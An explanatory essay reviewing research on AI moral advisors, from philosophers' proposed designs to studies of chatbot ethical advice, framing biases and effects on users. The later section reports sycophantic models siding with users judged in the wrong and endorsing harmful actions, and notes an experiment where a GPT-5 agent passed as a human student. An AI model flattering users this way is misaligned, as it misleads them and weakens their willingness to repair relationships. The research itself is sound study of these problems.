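In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) calls his expanded version SocrAI. It would use virtual reality to show users a situation from another person's position. He expected it to process information faster than a human teacher and to be available at any hour, but to be worse at conversation. He wrote this before ChatGPT was released, and the teacher's advantage in conversation is now much smaller.

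One objection is that questions also steer people. The woman may order the pizza if the assistant first asks her to imagine the animal's last hour, but the steak if it first asks her to imagine her father's face. It can't ask about everything before the waiter comes back, so it has to leave some considerations out.

Lara replies that SocrAI would be neutral about which values are right. It would require only good reasoning, such as consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts, and would present as many defensible positions as possible. Many moral views fail these standards because they rest on false beliefs or contradict themselves. Correcting a false belief about farming still leaves the woman free to decide how much animals matter.

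But some of the proposed functions are less neutral. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to press users for a single criterion that makes all their judgments coherent. W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, would have rejected that demand. The assistant would also prompt users to think more carefully when they depart from common sense, which in many places would mean questioning vegans more than meat-eaters. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suspect that the emphasis on logical rigour leaves too little room for emotion in moral reasoning.

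An assistant therefore can't be expected to be completely neutral, but designers can limit how much it steers users and make the steering easier to see. They could have it raise the strongest consideration on each side, vary the order, and explain on request why it asked a question. Lara already wants users to be able to pause the conversation and ask where the assistant's information comes from.

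Users also have to want the questions. Lara admits that this kind of help will appeal mainly to people who share Socrates' view that an unexamined life is not worth living. Even they might not want to be questioned on social occasions. He hopes that people will act on conclusions they have worked out for themselves. He also hopes they will trust a machine's observations more than a teacher's, but a user who trusts the machine that much may defer to it instead of working out their own conclusions.

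### Telling her or getting her to look

Landes and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing authority from inspiration. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or point out of the window. She learns the same fact either way, but if she looks for herself, her knowledge doesn't depend on his word. An "authority machine" would tell the woman what to order, while an "inspiration machine" would help her see the reasons and make up her own mind.

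The kind of help an assistant gives depends on whether the user treats its output as a ruling or as something to think about, not on how the sentence is phrased. Asking a user whether she is *sure* she wants the steak may in effect tell her not to order it. But telling her that steak is right because it will give her the most pleasure may help her notice how weak that reason is.

One advantage of inspiration is that the source need not be wise or even serious. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics wrong in her paper, and she thinks back and finds a real mistake. A chatbot with no moral understanding could help someone in the same way. But people usually ignore remarks they don't take seriously, and Sonja would be more likely to check her work if a statistics expert had asked about it. So designers need users to take an assistant seriously enough to think about what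 it says, but not so seriously that they obey it.

A Socratic assistant can still become an authority, because a user can treat its leading questions as verdicts. Landes and colleagues think dialogue prevents this, which is too optimistic if, as they say, an assistant's authority depends on the user's attitude. Only experiments can show how often users do this.

They also set a demanding standard for moral enhancement. It must improve a person's motives, so that she does what is right for its own sake. By this standard, she has not improved if she orders the pizza only because an assistant told her to. The standard is reasonable for education, but her order affects the cattle in the same way whatever her motives are.

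### What her past choices suggest

Giubilini and colleagues think other designs rely too much on people's ability to identify their values by looking inward. People also learn what they care about from what they do, their friends may notice patterns they miss, and their values change with experience. Their proposed system, iSAGE, is a language model adapted to one person's writings, social media posts, questionnaire answers and perhaps recorded behaviour. The user would choose the material, and the model could run on her own device to protect her privacy.

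Their example of a hard choice is an environmentalist who must decide whether to fly to see her distant family. In the steakhouse case, iSAGE might point out that the woman has eaten less meat every year except when she is with her father, and that she has often written about regretting those meals. A list of her stated values might not reveal this.

But the pattern does not determine what she should do. She may eat meat with her father because she values their time together, or because she is afraid of an argument. A system that treated all her habits as values would be imitating her again. Giubilini and colleagues hope iSAGE would also help people think about who they want to become, which would give the woman a chance to reject the pattern.

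An inaccurate portrait could also influence her, much as random assessments attributed to psychologists influenced people in Chan and colleagues' kidney experiments. iSAGE would be safer if it showed her the passages behind each inference and let her correct the inference. Giubilini and colleagues present iSAGE as hypothetical and say its feasibility depends on further technical progress.

### Mentors who disagree with one another

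Volkman and Gabriels think the neutral Socratic assistant is too bland. The real Socrates had opinions, and they doubt that people gain much wisdom from talking with a partner who has none. They propose a collection of AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that argue with the user and with one another. A virtual Epictetus might tell the woman that she controls her own conduct but not her father's mood, while a virtual Confucius might ask what she owes a parent.

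They base this design on how people have improved their moral views, by arguing with others in conversation and in books. They think AI should enrich that process, as books did. They would judge success by how clearly, persuasively, deeply and sensitively a person takes part in moral discussion, since there is no agreed list of right answers. They admit that so many perspectives could make moral improvement harder, but they think philosophy should make it harder.

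Technology is no longer a serious obstacle to building such mentors. By 2022, researchers had trained GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his. Two greater problems are that someone has to choose the traditions and that the woman could drop any mentor that annoyed her. She could also talk to the Epictetus and Confucius mentors for an hour and never mention her worry to her father. To improve discussion among people, the mentors would have to help her start that conversation. Volkman and Gabriels themselves say the mentors are tools, more like interactive books than real mentors.

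Human mentors also teach by example, which is harder for an AI. Liu, Moore and colleagues point out in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022) that children learn virtue partly from adults who behave well. An advisor that only talks has never given up a favourite dish or disappointed a parent. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that later versions of an AI advisor could describe what admired people did in similar situations. An assistant that dealt with the restaurant for the woman could be honest and polite to the staff, but it could not show her how to make a sacrifice. A good human mentor also knows when to step back, whereas an AI advisor is always available.

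### What people do with the advice

Liu and colleagues' main objections to the artificial moral advisor are psychological. Users may ignore its advice, accept it without thinking, or follow it only when it suits them. People often accept or reject information depending on whether it fits their politics, and more education does not reliably prevent this. Liu and colleagues cite studies that found the same pattern with recommendations from AI. If the woman wants the steak, she may welcome advice to order it and dismiss advice to order the pizza. An advisor that learned from her reactions would then pick up her biases and recommend what she already preferred.

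Each objection has a partial answer. People also ignore good advice from friends and books, so an advisor that is easy to ignore does less good, but that doesn't make it harmful. Being easy to ignore does, however, undermine Giubilini and Savulescu's claim that unwelcome advice would force people to reflect. The Socratic assistant asks the user to answer first, which makes passive acceptance harder. Mentors who disagree make it harder for her to hear only what she likes, and designers can avoid training an assistant on her approval.

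The same person may be passive about some questions and selective about others. If the woman has no view about leather, she may adopt the assistant's. On meat, she may follow it only when it agrees with her, which would reinforce the view she already held.

Liu and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man is torn between going to war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest whose leanings he knows, he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the adviser. The woman would do the same if she picked a vegan version of the adviser. But she chooses the answer only as far as she can predict the advice, and even an adviser whose views she knows may give her a fact or an argument she did not expect.

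Another objection is that people's values are less stable than the advisor needs them to be, as the repeated kidney surveys also suggested. A single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change their priorities. Liu and colleagues think some of this variation is a useful response to circumstances, so an advisor that enforced consistency could make people's judgments worse. A system like iSAGE could track these changes, but it would still need to ask the user which ones she endorses.

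Liu and colleagues see more promise in hospitals, where clinicians share a framework of four principles and trained ethicists could help design the system. They are still cautious, partly because IBM's Watson, the model for Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, gave some unsafe recommendations for treating cancer before IBM shelved the project in 2020. Doctors who relied on a moral advisor could also lose skill.

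Hospitals could reduce that risk by using different designs at different times. A surgeon with a few minutes to allocate a kidney has no time for a Socratic dialogue, so a recommendation with its main reasons would help him more. When he reviews the decision the following week, the assistant could ask him questions instead, so that he practises reasoning through such cases himself.

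## How good is the moral advice that AI systems give now?

Most of the moral assistants that philosophers have designed do not exist yet, so people who want moral help from AI usually ask a general chatbot. People tend to rate a chatbot's moral advice highly when researchers don't tell them who wrote it. But highly rated advice can still be unsound. It may leave out something important, or the chatbot might have given the opposite advice if the user had worded the question differently. Someone who reads only one answer cannot detect that inconsistency.

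### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared his advice on 20 dilemmas with advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would not decide the result. All 20 dilemmas were published after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers in training.

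The 187 recruited raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of 18 scholars and clergy. They did not know who had written which advice. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly. The results rule out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point.

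Other participants saw both answers side by side and chose GPT-4's as more useful 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent for the public, 55.5 for the experts and 51.3 for the students, and only the public's preference was statistically significant on its own. Only 11 experts were assigned to make this comparison, so their result does not rule out a clear preference for either adviser.

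In a second experiment, 642 members of the public each considered five of the same dilemmas. One group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT, without seeing any advice. The other two groups read both answers first.

| What participants saw | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources named | 53.2% | 46.8% |
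| Both answers, with their sources hidden | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Reading the advice seems to have made people much more open to AI, but the first group also answered a different question. They said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which answer was more useful to the reader who had asked. Someone might prefer to consult a person and still think the chatbot's answer was better. The last two groups are easier to compare because they answered the same question about the same advice. Naming the sources reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

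In four dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its advice. These tended to be less emotional questions, such as whether it is all right to move someone's unattended things on a beach. Appiah said clearly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Meincke and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, got a stronger result with a later model, GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's on 50 dilemmas from the same column. Ratings of nuance did not differ significantly. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of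 these columns.

Both studies show that ordinary readers find a chatbot's moral advice at least about as good as a respected philosopher's. They do not show that the advice is equally sound, because readers may be responding partly to how well it is written. Appiah's answers also can't be treated as the correct ones, since other philosophers would disagree with some of them.

### Moral Turing tests

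In a moral Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's replies about right and wrong from a person's. A computer could fail by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so the philosophers who proposed the test also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are morally better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions with GPT-4. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. They then paired the best student answer about each act with GPT-4's. The 286 American adults who compared the answers rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students, but not more compassionate. Only seven of them suspected that a computer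 had written any of the answers.

The researchers then told participants that one answer in each pair came from a computer. About 80 per cent of participants correctly identified the computer's answer more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test despite passing the comparative one. Many participants said they had recognised the computer's answers by their word choice and length, which may also have influenced the earlier ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course are also much easier to outperform than Appiah.

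Garcia, Qian and Palminteri tested two older GPT-3.5 models in *A moral Turing test* (2026). Participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written an answer 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with the other. They agreed more with the later model than with people about the most disturbing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. But overall they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. This fits the finding by Meincke and colleagues that people think less of the same advice when they know it comes from an AI.

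So people can undervalue a chatbot's advice because of its source, or overvalue it because of its style. Researchers need to test the advice without relying on anyone's impression of it.

### The same dilemma asked two ways

One way to evaluate a model's moral advice is to check whether it stays the same when only the wording of the question changes. This doesn't require deciding which advice is right. Suppose the woman at her father's birthday dinner asks a chatbot whether she should share the steak, and it says no. If it would also say no when asked whether she should refuse the steak, its advice depends on her phrasing.

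In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published four studies of the moral advice AI models give in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how they first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

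Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. People have this bias, but the models tested had it more strongly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

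The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Cheung and colleagues tested this with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Switching between equivalent wordings of a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o did not show this bias in another set of dilemmas, so the strength of the bias may depend on the model and the questions.

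These biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases and the version without that training had neither, though this comparison covers only one family of models. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single answers, and people rating a single answer would not mark it down for contradicting what the model told someone else. Maier told Dolan that nobody had yet tested how much the biased advice influences the people who receive it.

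*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to newer models and 218 dilemmas. In one of them, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that favors killing the deer should answer yes and then no. If it answers no both times, it leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

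| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Grok 4.3 answered "no" to both questions less than half as often as GLM-4.6, but it was about equally inconsistent because it often answered "yes" to both. A developer who measured only the bias toward inaction would miss this inconsistency.

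The figures overstate how often models would err on ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose contested dilemmas. These five models' average rate of double "no" answers was about 17 per cent on those dilemmas, but about 8 per cent on a random sample from the full pool. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because doing nothing always meant answering no.

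The models in the table had to answer without explaining themselves, unlike in normal use. When eight other models reasoned step by step before answering, their average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Some of those answers became double "yes" answers, though, so the share of consistent pairs rose only from 64 to 72 per cent. Having the models give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of double "no" answers to 40 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has given an answer that favours inaction, its later reasoning tends to support that answer.

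Other irrelevant details can also change models' moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite research in which incidental emotional context shifted these judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more encouraging. It asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of a situation, and found that irrelevant details affected how many features they listed more than what those features were about. Both results could be right, since a model might identify the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

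### How chatbots allocate kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, which tested nine models, none newer than 2025, also found that models and people weigh considerations differently. When one patient had the better claim in every respect, the models chose that patient, as did more than 90 per cent of people. But the models often chose differently from the majority when the considerations conflicted.

People generally gave a patient's age more weight than drinking habits, and many of the models did the reverse. For some models, a single fact decided every case. Two DeepSeek models always chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, whatever their health or drinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. When patients differed only in how many dependants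 they had, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, unlike most people.

The majority may be wrong, so disagreeing with it is not necessarily a mistake. A rule that lets no amount of other evidence outweigh drinking is harder to defend. But the experiment behind this finding used only two levels of drinking, one drink a month and five a day, so it can't show whether these models would be as rigid about smaller differences.

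The models were also more decisive than people. About 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's. The comparison is partly unfair, because the researchers questioned the same model many times but questioned many different people, and a single surgeon might also be quite consistent. Better evidence comes from the cases where participants could flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so in many cases, and the models hardly ever did. A surgeon who consulted one of these models about a close case would get a definite answer and no hint that other people find the choice difficult.

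Training can reduce the gap. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and had them predict each person's next ten choices. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as that of a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When the data included coin flips, the trained models learned to flip coins too, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

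A model's moral judgments can also follow people's closely overall and still differ from them in most individual cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. The ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

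### Testing for moral competence

An AI can give the right advice for the wrong reason. Suppose a chatbot recommends giving a kidney to the patient who has waited longer. It may have considered the patient's years on dialysis, or it may have produced the answer that usually follows questions like this one. If a patient in the next case has waited a long time only because of a clerical error, how the chatbot reaches its answer could affect who gets the kidney.

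Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, therefore distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's contrast between competence and performance, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg apply to people. But the worry about a chatbot is that its performance may exceed its competence, which is the reverse of the worry about the tired surgeon.

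Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for moral competence. They call the first the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The second is that moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has used. The third is pluralism. A model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, and its users around the world disagree about which is right.

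One proposal is to combine confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence, with adversarial tests, which look for evidence that it is lacking. For kidney allocation, a confirmatory test might change how long the organ is likely to last and check that the model's advice and reasons change accordingly. An adversarial test might describe a patient in the emotional language of a newspaper appeal, without adding any relevant fact, and check that the advice stays the same.

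No number of such tests could prove that a model acts for the right reasons, because a good enough imitation would pass them all. That matters greatly for deciding whether the model deserves moral credit, but less to the surgeon, who needs reliable advice in unfamiliar cases and would be well served by an imitation that never failed. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where roadmap contributor and philosopher Joshua May works, quotes the paper as making a similar practical point, that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

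Researchers have started to build tests that assess more than a model's verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores how well models identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them and combine them into a judgment. Zhu and Lazar report that models did as well as people or better on these tasks under favourable conditions. But *Position* (2026) argues that most tests still measure whether models share people's broad values, and few measure whether they can apply moral principles correctly to a particular case.

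### How models from 2026 do

The largest test of moral reasoning with results for 2026 models is MoReBench, which contains 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as mentioning a certain person's interests. Another AI model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) found that a model's results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it did on the dilemmas, and that models favoured certain moral theories, particularly Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

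Zhu and Lazar ran the test on newer models, using the 500 public dilemmas. On the original criteria, GPT-5.4 scored 70 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72 and Claude Opus 4.6 73. Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores are too low because many of the criteria are faulty. The philosophers were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, each about a single point. But some criteria combined several demands, so an answer could make the main point and still fail the criterion. After Zhu and Lazar had 44 per cent of the criteria rewritten to be more general, all three models scored between 89 and 90.

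They also asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's lists covered 88 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89 per cent. The models added many points of their own, often general ones such as separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers were more likely to mention concrete effects on someone's career or reputation.

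This is good evidence that current models know which considerations bear on a clearly described dilemma. The jump to 89 or 90 is less impressive. Two of the tested models helped rewrite the criteria, with GPT-5.4 proposing the new ones and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing them. The new criteria are also more general, which makes them easier to meet. The far smaller Gemma 3 4B also scored 89 on the revised test, which suggests that the test mostly measures whether an answer mentions the usual points. No philosophers have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

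Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method does not properly test whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis. A chatbot could list every consideration for and against sharing the steak and then say no because of how the woman phrased her question. The dilemmas also spell out the important facts. If the woman asked a chatbot herself, she would have to describe her own situation, and she might leave out how much the dinner means to her father, or make her preferred answer obvious, which invites sycophancy.

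## Does help from AI make people reason and act better?

Good moral advice from a chatbot may not help the people who use it. The woman at her father's birthday dinner could ignore the advice, or follow it and be no wiser the next time. To find out whether AI helps, researchers have to decide what counts as an improvement, then compare people who use AI with people who don't. Most have measured something easier to observe than moral conduct, such as how people argue, how they feel about another group or what they say they will do.

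### AI teammates in a moral discussion

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) counted giving more reasons and qualifications as improvement. They asked 217 university students whether a self-driving car should swerve, stay on course or choose at random if it could save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. Each student answered alone, discussed the case online for ten minutes in a group of three, and then answered alone again.

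Some groups had three students, while others had two students and an AI agent based on GPT-5 that posed as a third. One version of the agent was friendly and looked for consensus, and the other was sceptical and questioned people's ideas. Fewer than three in ten of the students with an AI teammate realised it was an AI.

Two coders then classified the students' claims. "The car should swerve" is a simple claim. Adding "because ten people would die" gives a reason, and adding "unless the passenger is a child" gives a qualification. A student's score was the share of her claims that included a reason, a qualification or both. The average was 0.86 in groups with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian AI and 0.76 in human-only groups. The supportive AI's advantage over human-only groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the contrarian AI had no detectable effect.

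The score does not depend on whether a reason is good, so a student who would protect the passenger because he is rich gets as much credit as one who appeals to the number of lives at stake. The human-only groups also had one more student, which may have given each student less opportunity to explain. But groups with the contrarian AI had only two students too, and their scores did not rise, so group size alone probably does not explain the result.

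The contrarian AI was the closer of the two to the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, because it questioned what people said. It did not raise the score, which counts slightly against that design. But this was not a fair test of the design, because arguing with an unfamiliar AI about a car for ten minutes is very different from choosing to consult an assistant about your own life.

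About a fifth of the students changed their decision after the discussion. Jin and colleagues estimated the chance of a change at 30 per cent with the contrarian AI, 21 per cent with the supportive AI and 17 per cent without AI, but these estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. The reasons students wrote afterwards were not reliably more complex in the AI groups either. The supportive AI improved how students argued during the conversation, but there is little sign that the improvement lasted until they answered alone.

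Changing your mind after getting advice from AI doesn't prove that you reasoned better. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. So when someone adopts a view after reading a good argument for it, the argument may not be what persuaded them.

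### Conversations meant to reduce prejudice

Prejudice often involves false beliefs about other people, which gives researchers a firmer standard for judging whether AI helps. In one of five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 American Democrats and Republicans discussed environmental policy for ten minutes with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Beforehand, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican was moderately in favour.

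After the conversation, people estimated the other party's views more accurately, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and rated that party 4.3 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots did exaggerate partisan views, and the Republican one scored 3.08 for environmental attitudes while real Republicans scored 3.73. But its score was still closer to the truth than Democrats' earlier estimates. The study had no control group, so some of the gain in accuracy might come from answering the same questions twice.

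Almost anyone would count a more accurate belief as an improvement. Warmth is more debatable, because a person can have good reasons to dislike a party's policies and the people who support them. Neither is conduct, so Lira Luttges and colleagues also gave people a choice with a small but real consequence. After five minutes with a chatbot, 1,069 people chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, and then had to do what they had chosen. Of those who had talked about immigration with a chatbot representing the other party, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

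That is good evidence of a small effect on behaviour, but the choice came straight after the chat. Another of the studies followed 1,104 Democrats for a week. Immediately after the chat, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans about ten points more warmly than the control group did. A week later the difference was one point, which was not statistically significant. Combining these data with a follow-up to an earlier experiment did show a small lasting effect on warmth. Neither follow-up measured whether people were still more willing to talk to the other side.

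*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) found a gap between attitudes and behaviour in an experiment on immigration, even on the same day. In the experiment, 658 White American adults exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. The chatbot told some participants that immigrants from Latin America share a common American identity, and told others that immigrants can be both American and Latin American. With others, it stressed the differences between the groups. A control group talked about technology.

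Both inclusive conversations made people less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group. People who heard about a common identity also said they were somewhat more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing petitions (3.85 on a seven-point scale, against 3.45 in the control group). The evidence for this increase is weak because the overall comparison of the four groups was not statistically significant.

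The researchers then offered everyone an easy way to help, which was to type in an email address to receive emails from three organisations that help immigrants. The average number of sign-ups was 0.30 after the common-identity conversation, 0.31 after the dual-identity one and 0.27 in the control group, with no detectable difference between them. Few people signed up in any group, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

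AI can also help people from different groups talk to each other, rather than standing in for one of them. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) cites a study in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator joined live discussions between members of different ethnic groups, and anxiety and prejudice fell.

Donations are a more direct measure of conduct. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), 658 people could donate from a fixed bonus in response to six appeals, some written by people and some by a language model. The AI-written appeals raised more, but authorship accounted for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in donations. Since all six appeals competed for the same bonus, the result shows that the AI wrote slightly more successful appeals, not that it made people more generous. It also does not show that people judged better, because a persuasive appeal can raise money for a useless charity too.

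### Advice that takes the user's side

If the woman had refused the steak at dinner by calling her father cruel in front of the whole family, she might ask a chatbot the next morning whether she was in the wrong. She could be right about the cattle and still owe him an apology. A sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with or flatter its user, might tell her only that she stood up for her values.

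Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such answers are and how they affect people. They first gave 11 models three sets of material. One contained 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered, and the human answers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The article reports that the models did so 48 per cent more often, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent.

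The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models sided with that person in 51 per cent of cases. The third set consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

For the first and third sets, these percentages leave out the many answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of the 6,560 answers about harmful actions took a clear side, so outright endorsements were roughly a tenth of the total. When the researchers counted the unclear answers in other ways, the models still endorsed users much more than people did. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

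Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of sycophantic advice. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI-written reply that either defended them or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

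| Experiment | People | Sense of being right, sycophantic vs critical advice | Willingness to repair, sycophantic vs critical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were weaker for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views about them. Neither a neutral tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-written protected people from the influence. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Writing a letter for an experiment is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though it is easier than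 facing the person.

A likely reason for these effects is that the sycophantic replies included less about the other person's point of view. Yet participants rated them as better advice, trusted the AI more and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Some called the AI objective or fair. If the woman's chatbot took her side, she might be pleased with its advice and never ask what the evening had been like for her father.

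The live chats compared a flattering AI with a critical one, so they can't show how much harm the flattery did by itself. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, and no group went without advice. The difference in people's willingness to apologise could therefore come from flattery reducing it, criticism increasing it, or both.

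The live chats also don't show who was right, because nobody heard the other side of these conflicts. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong. For them, an AI that always disapproved gave worse advice than the flattering one, and being more willing to apologise was no improvement. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgment because a crowd of readers had found the person at fault, though the crowd could also be wrong.

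*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them over time. Sycophantic advice made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If that feeling lasts, people could take fewer of their problems to friends, who are more likely than a sycophantic AI to tell them they are wrong.

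### Handing over the dirty work

AI can also affect how people act without giving them advice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty in which people roll a die in private and report the result. They earn one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

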